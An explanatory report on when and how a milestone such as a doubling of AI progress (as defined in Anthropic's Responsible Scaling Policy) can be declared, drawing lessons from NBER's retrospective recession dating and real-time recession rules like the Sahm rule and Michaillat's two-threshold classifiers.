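# Real-time and retrospective declaration of AI capability milestones

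## What it means to declare a milestone, and why the date can come late

An AI capability milestone is a level of AI ability, or of AI's effect on research, that someone has defined in advance because reaching it should have consequences, such as a new duty or a warning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes as a milestone a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI's own work on AI research as a plausible cause. The company's plans for that point include keeping central logs of all its critical development work, using AI to search them for problems, and getting outside review of its published risk reports.

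A doubling in the pace of AI progress shows up as a steeper slope in a series of model scores, and the series gains a point only when there is a new model to test. Months can therefore go by before anyone can say with much confidence that the pace has doubled.

### Levels and rates

Many milestones can be declared promptly. If the milestone is that an AI system proves a named conjecture, it can be declared once someone has checked the proof. Scores on a fixed task are similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the automation of AI research, describes a test that the company runs at every model release, in which the model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. Anyone who had set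 a fourfold speedup as a milestone could have known whether a model had reached it when the test finished. Someone still has to run the test and publish the score, but more staff or a stricter deadline will shorten that delay.

One measurement can establish a level, but measuring a rate takes at least two, some time apart. Showing that a rate has changed takes enough measurements before and after the change to estimate both slopes. A doubling in the rate of progress is therefore hard to detect at first. After one month, the best model is only one month of ordinary progress above the old trend line, and one unusually good release could also have put it there. The gap widens with time, which makes the change easier to detect. More frequent tests or access to a lab's unreleased models can shorten the wait but not eliminate it. Milestones that require a lasting state, such as AI leading most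 of a lab's research quarter after quarter, involve the same delay because one good week does not establish them.

Anthropic's definition counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes, so in principle a forecast could trigger the milestone before the trend has formed. But the definition sets no standard for how firm the expectation must be, and much of the evidence for a forecast would come from a shorter stretch of the same trend. The baseline also requires historical data, because it is the fastest pace over at least three model generations in which AI contributed little to the research.

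Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows how late a change of pace can become clear. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. The data include a model from November 2025, so that date was set with at least nineteen months of hindsight. Measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, progress sped up in October 2024, by 40% compared with 90% on the index. A rule that required the pace to double would have come close to triggering on the index, but not on task length.

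Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a reason to expect such disagreements. No scale of AI capability has units that always mean the same amount of "better", whereas a degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". If that is right, whether progress is "twice as fast" depends partly on the chosen index, and more data on the same index will not remove that dependence.

A rule could attach the duty to a level instead of a rate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something close to this, in which labs would adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and wait to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lab can determine it without fitting a trend. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing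 the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A rule based on loss alone could therefore take effect promptly but miss much of what makes a model useful for research.

### Four dates and what separates them

The *crossing date* is when AI reaches the milestone. The *detection date* is when someone with access to the evidence first has good grounds to believe that it has. The *declaration date* is when a responsible body says so in public, and the *action date* is when the duty or safeguard tied to the milestone takes effect. The *declaration lag* is the time from crossing to declaration.

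Only the last two dates are matters of record. The crossing date is an estimate that later data can change. The detection date depends on what evidence the observer has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who knew only about Anthropic's public models could still have seen a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule out that reading. The dates can also fall out of order. A cautious lab may act on a suspicion before it declares anything, and a declaration based on a forecast may come before the crossing.

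A body that declares milestones also chooses how much delay to accept. It can make a *real-time declaration* from the data available at the time, which may turn out to be wrong, or it can hold off on a *retrospective declaration* until later data are unlikely to overturn it, as the committee that dates US recessions does.

The lag comes from waiting for data, confirming the result statistically, attributing it to AI, getting outside review and publishing. These steps can overlap, so the lag may be shorter than their combined length.

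New data on capability arrive only as often as new models do. Staff surveys are quicker. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used one to ask how much AI tools had raised people's speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. METR calls surveys flawed but useful. Its main worry is that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, so a lab could survey its staff every week and still be unsure how fast it is progressing.

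Confirming an acceleration means ruling out that the old trend, plus luck, produced the new data points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this by fitting several straight and upward-bending curves and comparing how well each predicts data not used to fit it. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. An aggregate can still mislead, because the mix of companies behind it can change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic at tenfold, so much of the speedup came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Similarly, a trend line through the best model from any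 lab can steepen when a faster-improving lab takes the lead.

Establishing the cause can also delay a declaration. The acceleration that Epoch AI dated to 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Even if the acceleration was real, it could fail Anthropic's test, which requires that AI's own research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty even for one of the more direct measures of progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. Better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all produce that fall. Anthropic's test requires a plausible link rather than proof, which shortens this part of the lag.

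Outside review adds to the delay. Anthropic's policy is to ask reviewers for public comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, but the wait has been longer. METR (2026) published its review of the February 2026 report on May 8, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, came out on November 5. A separate METR investigation of the company's research pace took eleven weeks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Some of this delay looks avoidable. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal data, and they could do much of their checking while the data come in.

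Publication schedules can add to the delay. Anthropic issues risk reports every three to six months, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before it appears. A change that began just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. But if the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Those 30 days start at the determination, so the rule does not shorten the time between a model reaching a milestone and the company detecting it.

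### Three quantities that people confuse

People often conflate three numbers when making claims about AI speeding up AI research. *Labour uplift* is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. The *algorithmic speedup* is how many times faster a lab finds training methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. The *progress multiple* is the current rate of overall capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Anthropic's milestone concerns the progress multiple, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researcher productivity.

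An example in the policy helps to show how far apart the numbers lie. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" compute grows ninefold. Double the rate means two normal years in one, or growth of 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year, so a progress multiple of 2 takes an algorithmic speedup of 3. More generally, if algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old rate of growth (on a logarithmic scale) and compute grows as before, then

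progress multiple = *s* × algorithmic speedup + (1 − *s*).

The required speedup is 3 when *s* is one half and 2.5 when it is two thirds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets the same range, about 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

An increase in research labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR, assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the algorithmic speedup is the square root of the labour uplift when compute stays fixed. An algorithmic speedup of 2 to 3 times then requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. She puts the present requirement higher, at perhaps 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

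The formulas can also convert labour uplift into a progress multiple. An uplift of 2 gives an algorithmic speedup of about 1.4 and, with *s* at one half, a progress multiple of only 1.2. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even a fourfold uplift would give a progress multiple of about 1.5, well short of the milestone.

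The results of these conversions depend on their assumptions. Thomas Kwa, in a note that METR (2026) published in July, guessed that the overall uplift to research and development would reach 2 at a labour uplift of about 3.5, but others at METR disagree with his model. His guess may differ from Cotra's figure partly because the two refer to the doubling of different quantities. If only the algorithmic speedup has to double, her square-root rule gives a labour uplift of 4, which is close to his guess. If experiments limit research more tightly than a Cobb-Douglas function allows, even a very large labour uplift might never double progress.

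### Acceleration without new hardware

*Software-driven acceleration* is faster AI progress from better algorithms and AI research labour, without more computing hardware. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies can work in parallel and around the clock, as far as the available compute allows.

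Growth that depends on hardware has to wait for chip factories, power lines and buildings. A lab can use a better training method on machines it already has, and the resulting model can help look for the next improvement. Each cycle could therefore take much less time than a round of construction, and the cycles could get shorter.

It is disputed whether they will. Experiments still need compute. The slower steps of a process also limit how much is gained by speeding up one step (Amdahl's law), and Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck once AI was writing so much of it. Cotra's argument adds diminishing returns. Because the human workforce grows at about its old rate, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new speed. The dispute depends on whether each gain in AI capability adds more research power than the next gain requires. If it does,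 progress will keep accelerating beyond a doubling, and a declaration lag of a given length will cover more and more progress.

### Too early or too late

A body that declares a milestone too early raises a *false alarm* by announcing a crossing that has not happened. This harms the company first. It adds safeguards it did not yet need, releases more slowly and loses ground to competitors, and people will take its next warning less seriously. Some of the harm reaches everyone else. Chan and colleagues mention hasty responses such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions, and Anthropic argues that a slowdown that merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

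When the declaration comes too late, AI research runs at the new pace under safeguards designed for the old one. The public and governments that needed the time to prepare bear most of that risk, while the company continues to benefit commercially. A disaster would hurt the company too, but it would bear only part of the loss.

The party that usually detects a crossing first has its own reasons to ask for another quarter of data. The extra data would improve the estimate, so asking for it is not evidence of bad faith. But these incentives make it important who decides when the evidence is sufficient. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment.

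## How US recessions are dated after the fact, and how far the comparison goes

The Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) has announced turning points in the US economy since 1978, and it has chosen to announce them late. The NBER is a private non-profit organisation, and its president appoints the committee's members, who all specialise in macroeconomics or business cycles. Researchers, journalists and politicians use the committee's list of recessions because the US government doesn't publish its own. The committee's record is useful for thinking about AI because it shows how long careful people wait before calling a turning point when nothing forces them to decide sooner.

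### What the committee looks for

NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An episode must meet all three criteria (depth, diffusion and duration) to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weaker one on another. A recession runs from a *peak*, the month when activity is highest, to a *trough*, the month when it is lowest. Because the term refers only to the period when activity is falling, activity can still be low after a recession ends. Payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014, almost five years after the end of the 2007–09 recession.

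The committee works mainly from six monthly series. Four measure income (excluding government transfers), consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production, all adjusted for inflation. The other two count jobs, one from a survey of employers and one from a survey of households. For quarterly dates the committee also uses gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income, which estimates the same output by adding up incomes instead of spending. The committee has no formula for combining these series, and it can use others. In 2020 it gave weight to new claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally discounts, because the monthly job surveys cover the period around the 12th of the month and had missed the collapse in late March.

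The series rarely turn in the same month. In 1990, according to NBER's announcement of April 25, 1991, payroll employment peaked in June, real income in July, sales in August and industrial production in September, and the committee chose July as the official peak. The gaps can be much wider. NBER's announcement of November 26, 2001 shows employment peaking eleven months after the official peak of 1973, and real sales peaking ten months before the official peak of January 1980.

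NBER's memo of January 7, 2008 says the committee waits until it has enough data "to avoid the need for major revisions". It does not declare a peak until the decline is deep enough to count as a recession even if activity starts rising again at once. According to the 2001 announcement, the members applied this test by asking what they would decide if the economy turned around immediately after the latest data point. They were unsure until the October figures arrived. Those figures showed that employment had fallen by about 0.7%, two-thirds of the drop in an average recession, and industrial production by close to 6%, compared with an average of 4.6%. The committee concluded that there was a recession. It then considered when the recession had begun and settled on March, although real income was still rising.

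In the same announcement, the committee said that without the attacks of September 11 the decline might have been too mild to qualify as a recession. If so, nobody could have known in August 2001 that a recession had begun in March, however good the statistics, because the answer depended on events that had not happened yet. Better data can shorten the part of the lag that comes from ignorance, but some lag will remain because the definition makes a month's status depend on later months.

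The other reason to wait is that the statistics get revised. Jeffrey Frankel, who sat on the committee for 25 years, gives a British example in *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (2020). Most advanced countries define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP. Under that rule the United Kingdom had a recession in 2011–12, which politicians and researchers cited in good faith until a revision in 2013 erased it. In the United States, early figures cited by the Dallas Fed showed GDP falling at annual rates of 1.6% and 0.9% in the first two quarters of 2022, and some commentators declared a recession. The committee did not, because employment and industrial production were growing. Two years later a revision changed the second quarter's small fall to a small rise, as Frankel notes in *BEA revision confirms no recession in 2022* (2024).

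Revisions on this scale are still routine. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reports that the annual revision lowered industrial production, measured relative to January 2025, by about 1.4 percentage points. The latest estimate of annualized third-quarter GDP growth rose by 0.9 percentage points. The revision to industrial production brought it closer to the employment figures, but a gap remains between GDP and the labour-market indicators.

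### Every announcement since 1980

NBER did not formally announce turning points before 1979. The dates below come from its procedure page and match its separate list of statements, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

| Peak | Announced | Lag in months | Trough | Announced | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 8, 1981 | 12 |
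| July 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 8, 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 22, 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 17, 2003 | 20 |
| December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 |

The committee took an average of seven months to announce peaks and fifteen to announce troughs. Troughs take longer because the committee has to be confident that any new downturn would be a separate recession and not a continuation of the old one. The longest wait ended on December 22, 1992, when NBER announced a trough and explained that GDP had not passed its previous peak until the third quarter of that year. Payroll employment had kept falling until January 1992, ten months after the trough the committee eventually chose.

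Some of these announcements came too late to be of any use during the recession. The committee announced the start of the 1990–91 recession the month after it ended, and still called it "current". In June 2020 the committee announced the start of a downturn that had ended in April. In November 2001 it described a recession as "underway" in the month it later chose as the recession's last. The 1980 recession had about one month left when the committee announced it. Only in 1981–82 and 2007–09 did the announcement come with much of the recession still ahead.

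The NBER committee declared the 2020 peak faster than any other because the fall was so large, though it could not yet know whether the downturn would last more than a few months. In its June 8, 2020 announcement, the committee cited the "unprecedented magnitude" of the drop in employment and production and its reach across the whole economy, and said the episode would count as a recession even if it proved brief. It was the shortest on record. In *Fastest-Ever NBER Recession Dating* (2020), the economist Francis Diebold thinks long lags are right for an authoritative chronology, since the committee gets only one chance at each date, but he defends this early call as correct.

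However, a deeper recession is not necessarily announced sooner. By Diebold's measure, the 2007–09 recession was the deepest of the five between 1980 and 2009, yet its start took the longest to announce. The decline was shallow and uneven at first, and many indicators fell sharply only in the months just before the announcement. The speed of an announcement seems to depend on how fast evidence builds up after the turn, and in 2008 it built up slowly enough for a senior economist to badly misjudge the situation.

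### May 2008

On May 7, 2008, Edward Lazear, chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told journalists that "the data are pretty clear that we are not in a recession." Econbrowser's *Lazear Sees No Recession for U.S. Economy* (2008) records that he also said he would be very surprised if NBER later dated a recession to that period. The committee later dated the peak to December 2007, so the recession was in its fifth month when he spoke.

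He did have some evidence. The first estimate of first-quarter GDP showed growth at an annual rate of 0.6%. In a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *CEA Chief* (Ritholtz, 2008), he said that of the areas NBER watches, only retail sales and manufacturing had deteriorated as much as they do in a recession. He expected tax rebates and interest-rate cuts to bring solid growth in the second half of the year.

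Frankel, then a member of the dating committee, replied the same day in *White House Confidence that US is Not in Recession is Misplaced*. He argued that the 0.6% growth figure could easily double or become negative after revision. A buildup of unsold goods accounted for all of the growth, so final demand had fallen. A quarterly average could also hide a decline within the quarter, and a private monthly estimate of GDP had been falling since January. The jobs figures also pointed to a recession, which might have started in January. Frankel allowed that the economy might have avoided a recession in the first quarter, but he rated the odds of one at some point that year as high.

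When the NBER announced the recession on December 1, 2008, it noted that the standard GDP estimates still showed slight growth in both of the first two quarters of that year. The committee relied on other evidence, above all payroll employment, which had fallen every month since December 2007. Frankel later wrote that if the committee had used the two-quarter rule, it would have had to wait another year and a half for the crucial revision to GDP. In this case, judging from several series was faster than applying a mechanical rule and less exposed to revision.

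Lazear's mistake was mainly overconfidence. "Not clearly in a recession" would have been a fair reading of the GDP data, but "pretty clear that we are not" required ignoring the employment figures and the history of revisions. An official's interest in the answer is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. Some bloggers at the time blamed politics for Lazear's mistake, but the White House's *How do economists determine whether the economy is in a recession* (2022) also argued that a recession was unlikely when the administration had just as much reason to want that to be true, and the later data supported it.

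### What two members would change

Christina and David Romer, both of them members of the committee, assessed its method in *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019), writing for themselves and not for NBER. Their first question was whether recessions are a real category at all, or just an arbitrary line drawn across a smooth range of good and bad quarters. To find out, they used a model that James Hamilton had introduced in 1989. It assumes that GDP growth in each quarter comes from one of two regimes,

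growth = average for the current regime + random noise,

with a fixed probability each quarter of switching from one regime to the other. The model contains no information about NBER's dates, and nothing in it requires either regime to look like a recession.

The model, fitted to US data from 1947 to 2019, produced a good regime with average growth of 3.9% a year and a bad one with average growth of −1.6%. The economy spent 14% of its time in the bad regime, in spells that lasted 3.3 quarters on average, which implies about five years of normal growth between them. For most quarters the estimated probability of being in the bad regime was close to 0 or 1, and NBER had already called most of the high-probability quarters recessions. The match improved when the Romers averaged the model's results with those of similar models of employment and unemployment. This is good evidence that the committee's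 judgement tracks something in the economy.

They were less happy with the definition, which they called "quite vague". It does not specify how large a "significant" decline is, what counts as "economic activity" or how much weight each series gets. The criteria have also changed over the decades. For example, NBER researchers once relied on unemployment and on figures that were not adjusted for inflation, but the committee now uses neither to date recessions.

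The Romers propose four changes. The most important is to define a recession by a large and rapid rise in *slack*, the gap between what the economy produces and what it could normally produce, instead of by a fall in activity. In a slow-growing economy, minor fluctuations can push activity down even when little is wrong. Japan had four candidate recessions under the current definition between 2012 and 2018, and unemployment rose in none of them. The Romers would also re-examine all the dates since the Great Depression. They would either redo the earlier dates or list them separately, because NBER set those in 1929 from narrative accounts and a few indexes with the trend removed. Finally, they want approximate numerical guidelines for terms such as "significant", to reduce the role of judgement without eliminating it.

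The proposal to re-examine dates goes against the practice of the committee, which has not changed any since 1978. Frankel says the committee would correct a date if it had to, but that a revision would be confusing and that the committee sees its job as being definitive rather than fastest. The Romers reply that statistical agencies revise GDP whenever better information comes in, and that recession dates are the same kind of estimate.

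Their own results show how uncertain some of those estimates are. The two-regime model, using slack and data up to 2019, gives a probability of only 21% that the economy was in recession in the first quarter of 2008, rising to 43% in the second and 91% in the third. Lazear was still wrong to call the matter clear, but the start of that recession remains uncertain even with more than a decade of later data.

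### What carries over to AI

Declaring that the pace of AI progress has doubled raises some of the same problems. One strong model release is not enough to establish a doubling, just as one bad month is not enough to establish a recession. The indicators can also conflict, as Epoch AI's capability index and task-length measure did. A body combining them would need either a formula chosen in advance or the kind of judgement the committee used in 2001, when three of its four main series had fallen but income had not.

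Recognition is delayed for similar reasons in both cases. George Hammond, an economist at the University of Arizona, attributes the delay in recognising a recession to the time it takes to publish data, the risk of later revisions, and the months that pass before a turn becomes visible. For a body declaring AI milestones, access to a lab's internal records would shorten the wait for data but not the time before a change becomes visible.

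The lags for troughs may be as relevant here as the shorter ones for peaks. The committee can announce a peak once the decline is big enough, but to announce a trough it must wait until the recovery has gone far enough that a relapse would count as a new recession. Judging whether AI progress has moved to a faster pace, rather than just had a good half-year, is more like announcing a trough.

The committee's two-step test looks like the most useful part to borrow. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles in January and a body reviews the evidence in July. The best model is then about six months of ordinary progress above the old trend. The body could ask whether that gap would be enough to count even if progress returned to its old pace the next day. If it had decided beforehand that six months was enough, and the measurements were good enough to establish the gap, it could declare the milestone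 in July and work out the crossing date afterwards, without predicting whether the faster pace would last. If no figure had been set in advance, people would argue about the threshold already knowing who would meet it. The Romers make this complaint about the word "significant", and the problem would be more serious if a company's obligations depended on the answer.

Their case for revisable dates also seems stronger for AI than for recessions. The committee delays partly so that it almost never has to correct itself. In May 2008 one of its members said publicly that they suspected a recession had begun in January. The committee announced the recession almost seven months after that remark. A body willing to publish a provisional finding, and to withdraw it if necessary, could have published one months earlier.

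### Where the comparison breaks down

In a recession the economy turns from growth to decline, so the committee can find the peak by looking for the month after which each series starts to fall. AI capability rises both before and after an acceleration, so the change to look for is a steeper slope, and how much steeper depends on the baseline. The Romers' slack measure is a closer analogue because it also uses a baseline, an estimate of where the economy would normally be. But the Romers could take their estimates of normal output and unemployment from the Congressional Budget Office, which publishes them back to 1949. Nobody has a comparable record of "normal" AI progress. Estimating the Romers' model also required repeated switches between regimes to establish what each one looked like.

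NBER's chronology lists 34 recessions since 1854. When the committee judged the 2001 decline, it could compare each series with its average path in the previous six recessions. The first doubling of AI progress caused by AI will have no earlier cases for comparison, so a declaring body will know much less about how often an apparent acceleration fades. The committee also gets new figures every month, and by November 2001 it had seven months of employment data since the peak. A lab whose best model improved every three months would need 21 months to collect seven readings, although each reading could include scores on many benchmarks.

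The evidence about recessions is also public. The December 2008 announcement lists its sources and gives the calculations needed to reproduce the committee's series. Frankel could answer Lazear within a day because both were using the same published statistics. But much of the best evidence on the pace of AI research consists of unreleased models, staff surveys and internal logs, which outsiders may see only in redacted form. If a lab's chief scientist said the data were pretty clear that progress had not doubled, few people outside the company would have the evidence to disagree.

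Independence matters more in that situation, and the committee is more independent than an AI company judging its own progress. James Stock, a Harvard economist and committee member, told Marketplace in *Who gets to decide if we are in a recession?* (2020) that letting the government declare recessions would create a conflict of interest. An AI company has the same kind of conflict when it decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and, unlike the White House in 2008, it also controls most of the data.

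Statisticians measure the US economy as a whole, but AI progress comes from several companies, which may speed up at different times. If one lab doubled its pace and the others did not, the industry average might hardly move, and the committee's diffusion criterion would count against a declaration. This criterion makes sense for recessions, since a slump confined to one sector is a different and usually smaller problem. It could be the wrong rule for AI safety, because one lab with much faster research might be enough to create the risk. A body that dates AI milestones therefore has to specify whose progress it is measuring and may need a separate date for each company.

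The committee can take its time because policymakers and forecasters do not wait for it. Jeremy Piger, an economist at the University of Oregon, told Marketplace that announcing a recession a year after it started is not very useful for policy. The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates based on its own reading of the data, and anyone who wants a quick signal can use a real-time indicator such as the Sahm rule, which tracks unemployment. The official dates mainly serve teachers and researchers, who need accuracy more than speed. An AI threshold may trigger safeguards, in which case declaring it late can delay them. The committee also sets itself no deadline, and it said in 2001 that it does not use forecasts. Both practices are poorly suited to a rule that is supposed to trigger a duty. Anthropic's definition does allow a forecast, since it counts a doubling that the company expects.

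Recessions also usually end soon, and those since 1945 have lasted ten months on average. By the time the committee is confident that one has started, the economy is often close to recovery, which central banks and governments have been trying to bring about. No one has established that an acceleration in AI research tends to end in the same way. If faster research leads to further acceleration, the pace could keep rising for as long as the declaring body waits.

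## Rules that call a turning point as it happens

Economists who can't wait for NBER to announce a turning point use rules that signal one from the latest data, and declaring an AI milestone in real time would need a similar rule. The best recession rules have detected US recessions some months before NBER announced them. But several well-known methods were late in 2008, when an early signal would have been most useful, and most gave a false alarm in 2023–24.

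### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed the best-known rule in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. Sahm's published data series, *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, defines that low as a three-month average too. For example, unemployment rates of 3.9%, 4.1% and 4.3% in three successive months average 4.1%, so the rule signals a recession if the lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6% or less.

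Averaging removes some of the random monthly variation that would cause false alarms. Measuring the rise from a recent low rather than from a fixed level allows for slow changes in the normal rate of unemployment. Sahm chose unemployment partly because each month's figure comes out at the start of the next month. GDP figures arrive later, are revised more, and would signal a recession only after at least two or three weak quarters.

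Sahm found that the rule, applied to the unemployment figures available at the time, would have caught all six recessions from the mid-1970s to 2009, on average within three months of their start. It would have triggered only during a recession or soon after one. In 2008 it would have triggered on the April figure, which came out at the start of May. At about that time, Edward Lazear was telling journalists that the data clearly showed no recession. NBER announced the recession seven months later.

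Sahm also pointed out that the early rise in unemployment does not predict how bad a recession will be. The rises before the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions were similar, but unemployment went on to increase more than twice as much in the second. Similarly, an early signal of faster AI progress might show that the pace had changed without showing how large the change would become.

The Sahm rule has had two tests since its publication. The first was easy, because unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% between February and April 2020. The second came in July 2024, when the rule next signaled a recession, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Three years with five reliable recession signals, five recession scares* (2025). That signal was almost certainly a false alarm. The October 2026 edition of Michaillat's *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) lists 15 US recessions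 since April 1929, the last in 2020, and NBER has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak. By October 2026 the Sahm indicator was back at 0.00.

The labour market had weakened. Michaillat, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, notes that vacancies per jobseeker fell from 2 to 1 between 2022 and 2024. But the ratio started very high, and he estimates that unemployment stayed below its full-employment rate throughout. The Sahm rule uses only the change in unemployment, so it can't distinguish a return to normal after a boom from the start of a slump.

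The Sahm rule also does less well outside the United States. Miyahara and Betschka (2026), in *Can the Sahm rule indicator signal recession in OECD countries?*, applied it to 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. The rule caught about two-thirds of recessions in their early months, and about a third of its alerts came when there was no recession. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) explains that the thresholds were chosen because they worked best on each country's past data, so the rule may well do worse on future recessions.

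### Statistical models in 2008

Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tried a more elaborate method. Their two-regime model is like the Romers', but it uses four monthly series: employment, industrial production, sales and income. In a 2008 paper, they ran the model on the figures that had been available at each date over about 30 years and compared the results with NBER's announcements. The model identified NBER's turning points without a false alarm. It was clearly faster than the committee at troughs, but had little advantage at peaks.

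The model did not signal the next recession until January 2009, a month after NBER announced it, according to a 2011 review by James Hamilton that Michaillat cites. A similar model that used only GDP was equally late. A third model, which used the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, put the probability of a recession at 50% in April 2007 and at 0.1% in August 2008, shortly before the worst of the downturn. Also in August 2008, the economist Edward Leamer applied a set of threshold rules to data on employment, unemployment and industrial production through June and found no recession, although the recession had begun in January.

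This doesn't show that a committee is better than a model, because the Sahm rule, had it existed, would have beaten both. But Chauvet and Piger had tested their model properly, on unrevised data over three decades, and its clean record still gave little idea of how it would do in the next recession.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Michaillat's method uses the job vacancy rate as well as the unemployment rate. In a recession, unemployment rises and vacancies fall. Because separate surveys measure the two, random errors in one are unlikely to appear in the other at the same time. A simple indicator combines them by taking the smaller of unemployment's rise from its recent low and the vacancy rate's fall from its recent high. It rises above zero only if both have moved.

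Michaillat tested 95,832 rules on data from April 1929 to December 2025. The rules differed in how they smoothed the data, how far back they went to find the low or high, and how they combined the two series. For each rule, he looked for thresholds that would have produced exactly one correctly timed signal for each of the 15 recessions and none at any other time. Only 1,028 rules had such thresholds, and none of those used unemployment alone.

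An indicator that passes usually works with a range of thresholds. The bottom of the range is about the highest value the indicator reached without a recession, and the top is about the lowest peak it reached during one. Michaillat treats every threshold in between as equally likely to be the right one. The recession probability therefore rises above zero when the indicator crosses the bottom of the range, which he calls an early warning, and reaches 100% at the top, the final warning. The range for his current indicator is 0.47 to 0.53 percentage points, so a reading of 0.50 would mean a 50% probability of recession.

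Michaillat simulated the method's use since 1978, choosing the indicator for each episode only from data that ended before it. The table gives the results in months after the start of each recession. He counts from the month after the peak, so NBER's lags are a month shorter here than in the earlier table.

| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
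| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The early warnings came about five months before NBER's announcements on average, but the final warnings came only a month and a half before. Both leads are slightly overstated because Michaillat dates each warning by the month the data describe, and the data come out in the first week of the following month. In 2020, the figures behind the final warning appeared only days before NBER's announcement. An algorithm that issues a warning only at 100% probability is therefore not much faster than the committee, and most of the time saved comes from publishing lower probabilities.

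The simulated method missed no recessions but gave one false alarm. Its recession probability rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100% in July 2024, the month the Sahm rule triggered.

Michaillat also checked how his method would have performed if he had chosen the indicators once and never updated them. The indicator chosen in 1978, which had a wide range between its thresholds, took 8.3 months on average to reach certainty in the four recessions since 1990, but its recession probability never went above 42% during the 2023–24 false alarm. The set of indicators chosen in 1985 took 5.3 months and peaked at 75%. The regularly updated method took 3.8 months and reached 100%. These results illustrate a trade-off between speed and avoiding false alarms, but they don't measure it precisely because the peak probabilities all come from one false alarm.

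### Why past records flatter a rule

A good record on past recessions can be misleading. The seven rules selected in the July 2025 edition of Michaillat's *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025) had each detected all 15 recessions since 1929 without a false alarm, with an average delay of 2.2 months. They put the probability that the United States was in recession in May 2025 at 71%. Michaillat fitted the current version with 2023–24 counted as a period without a recession, and it puts the probability for the same month at 0%.

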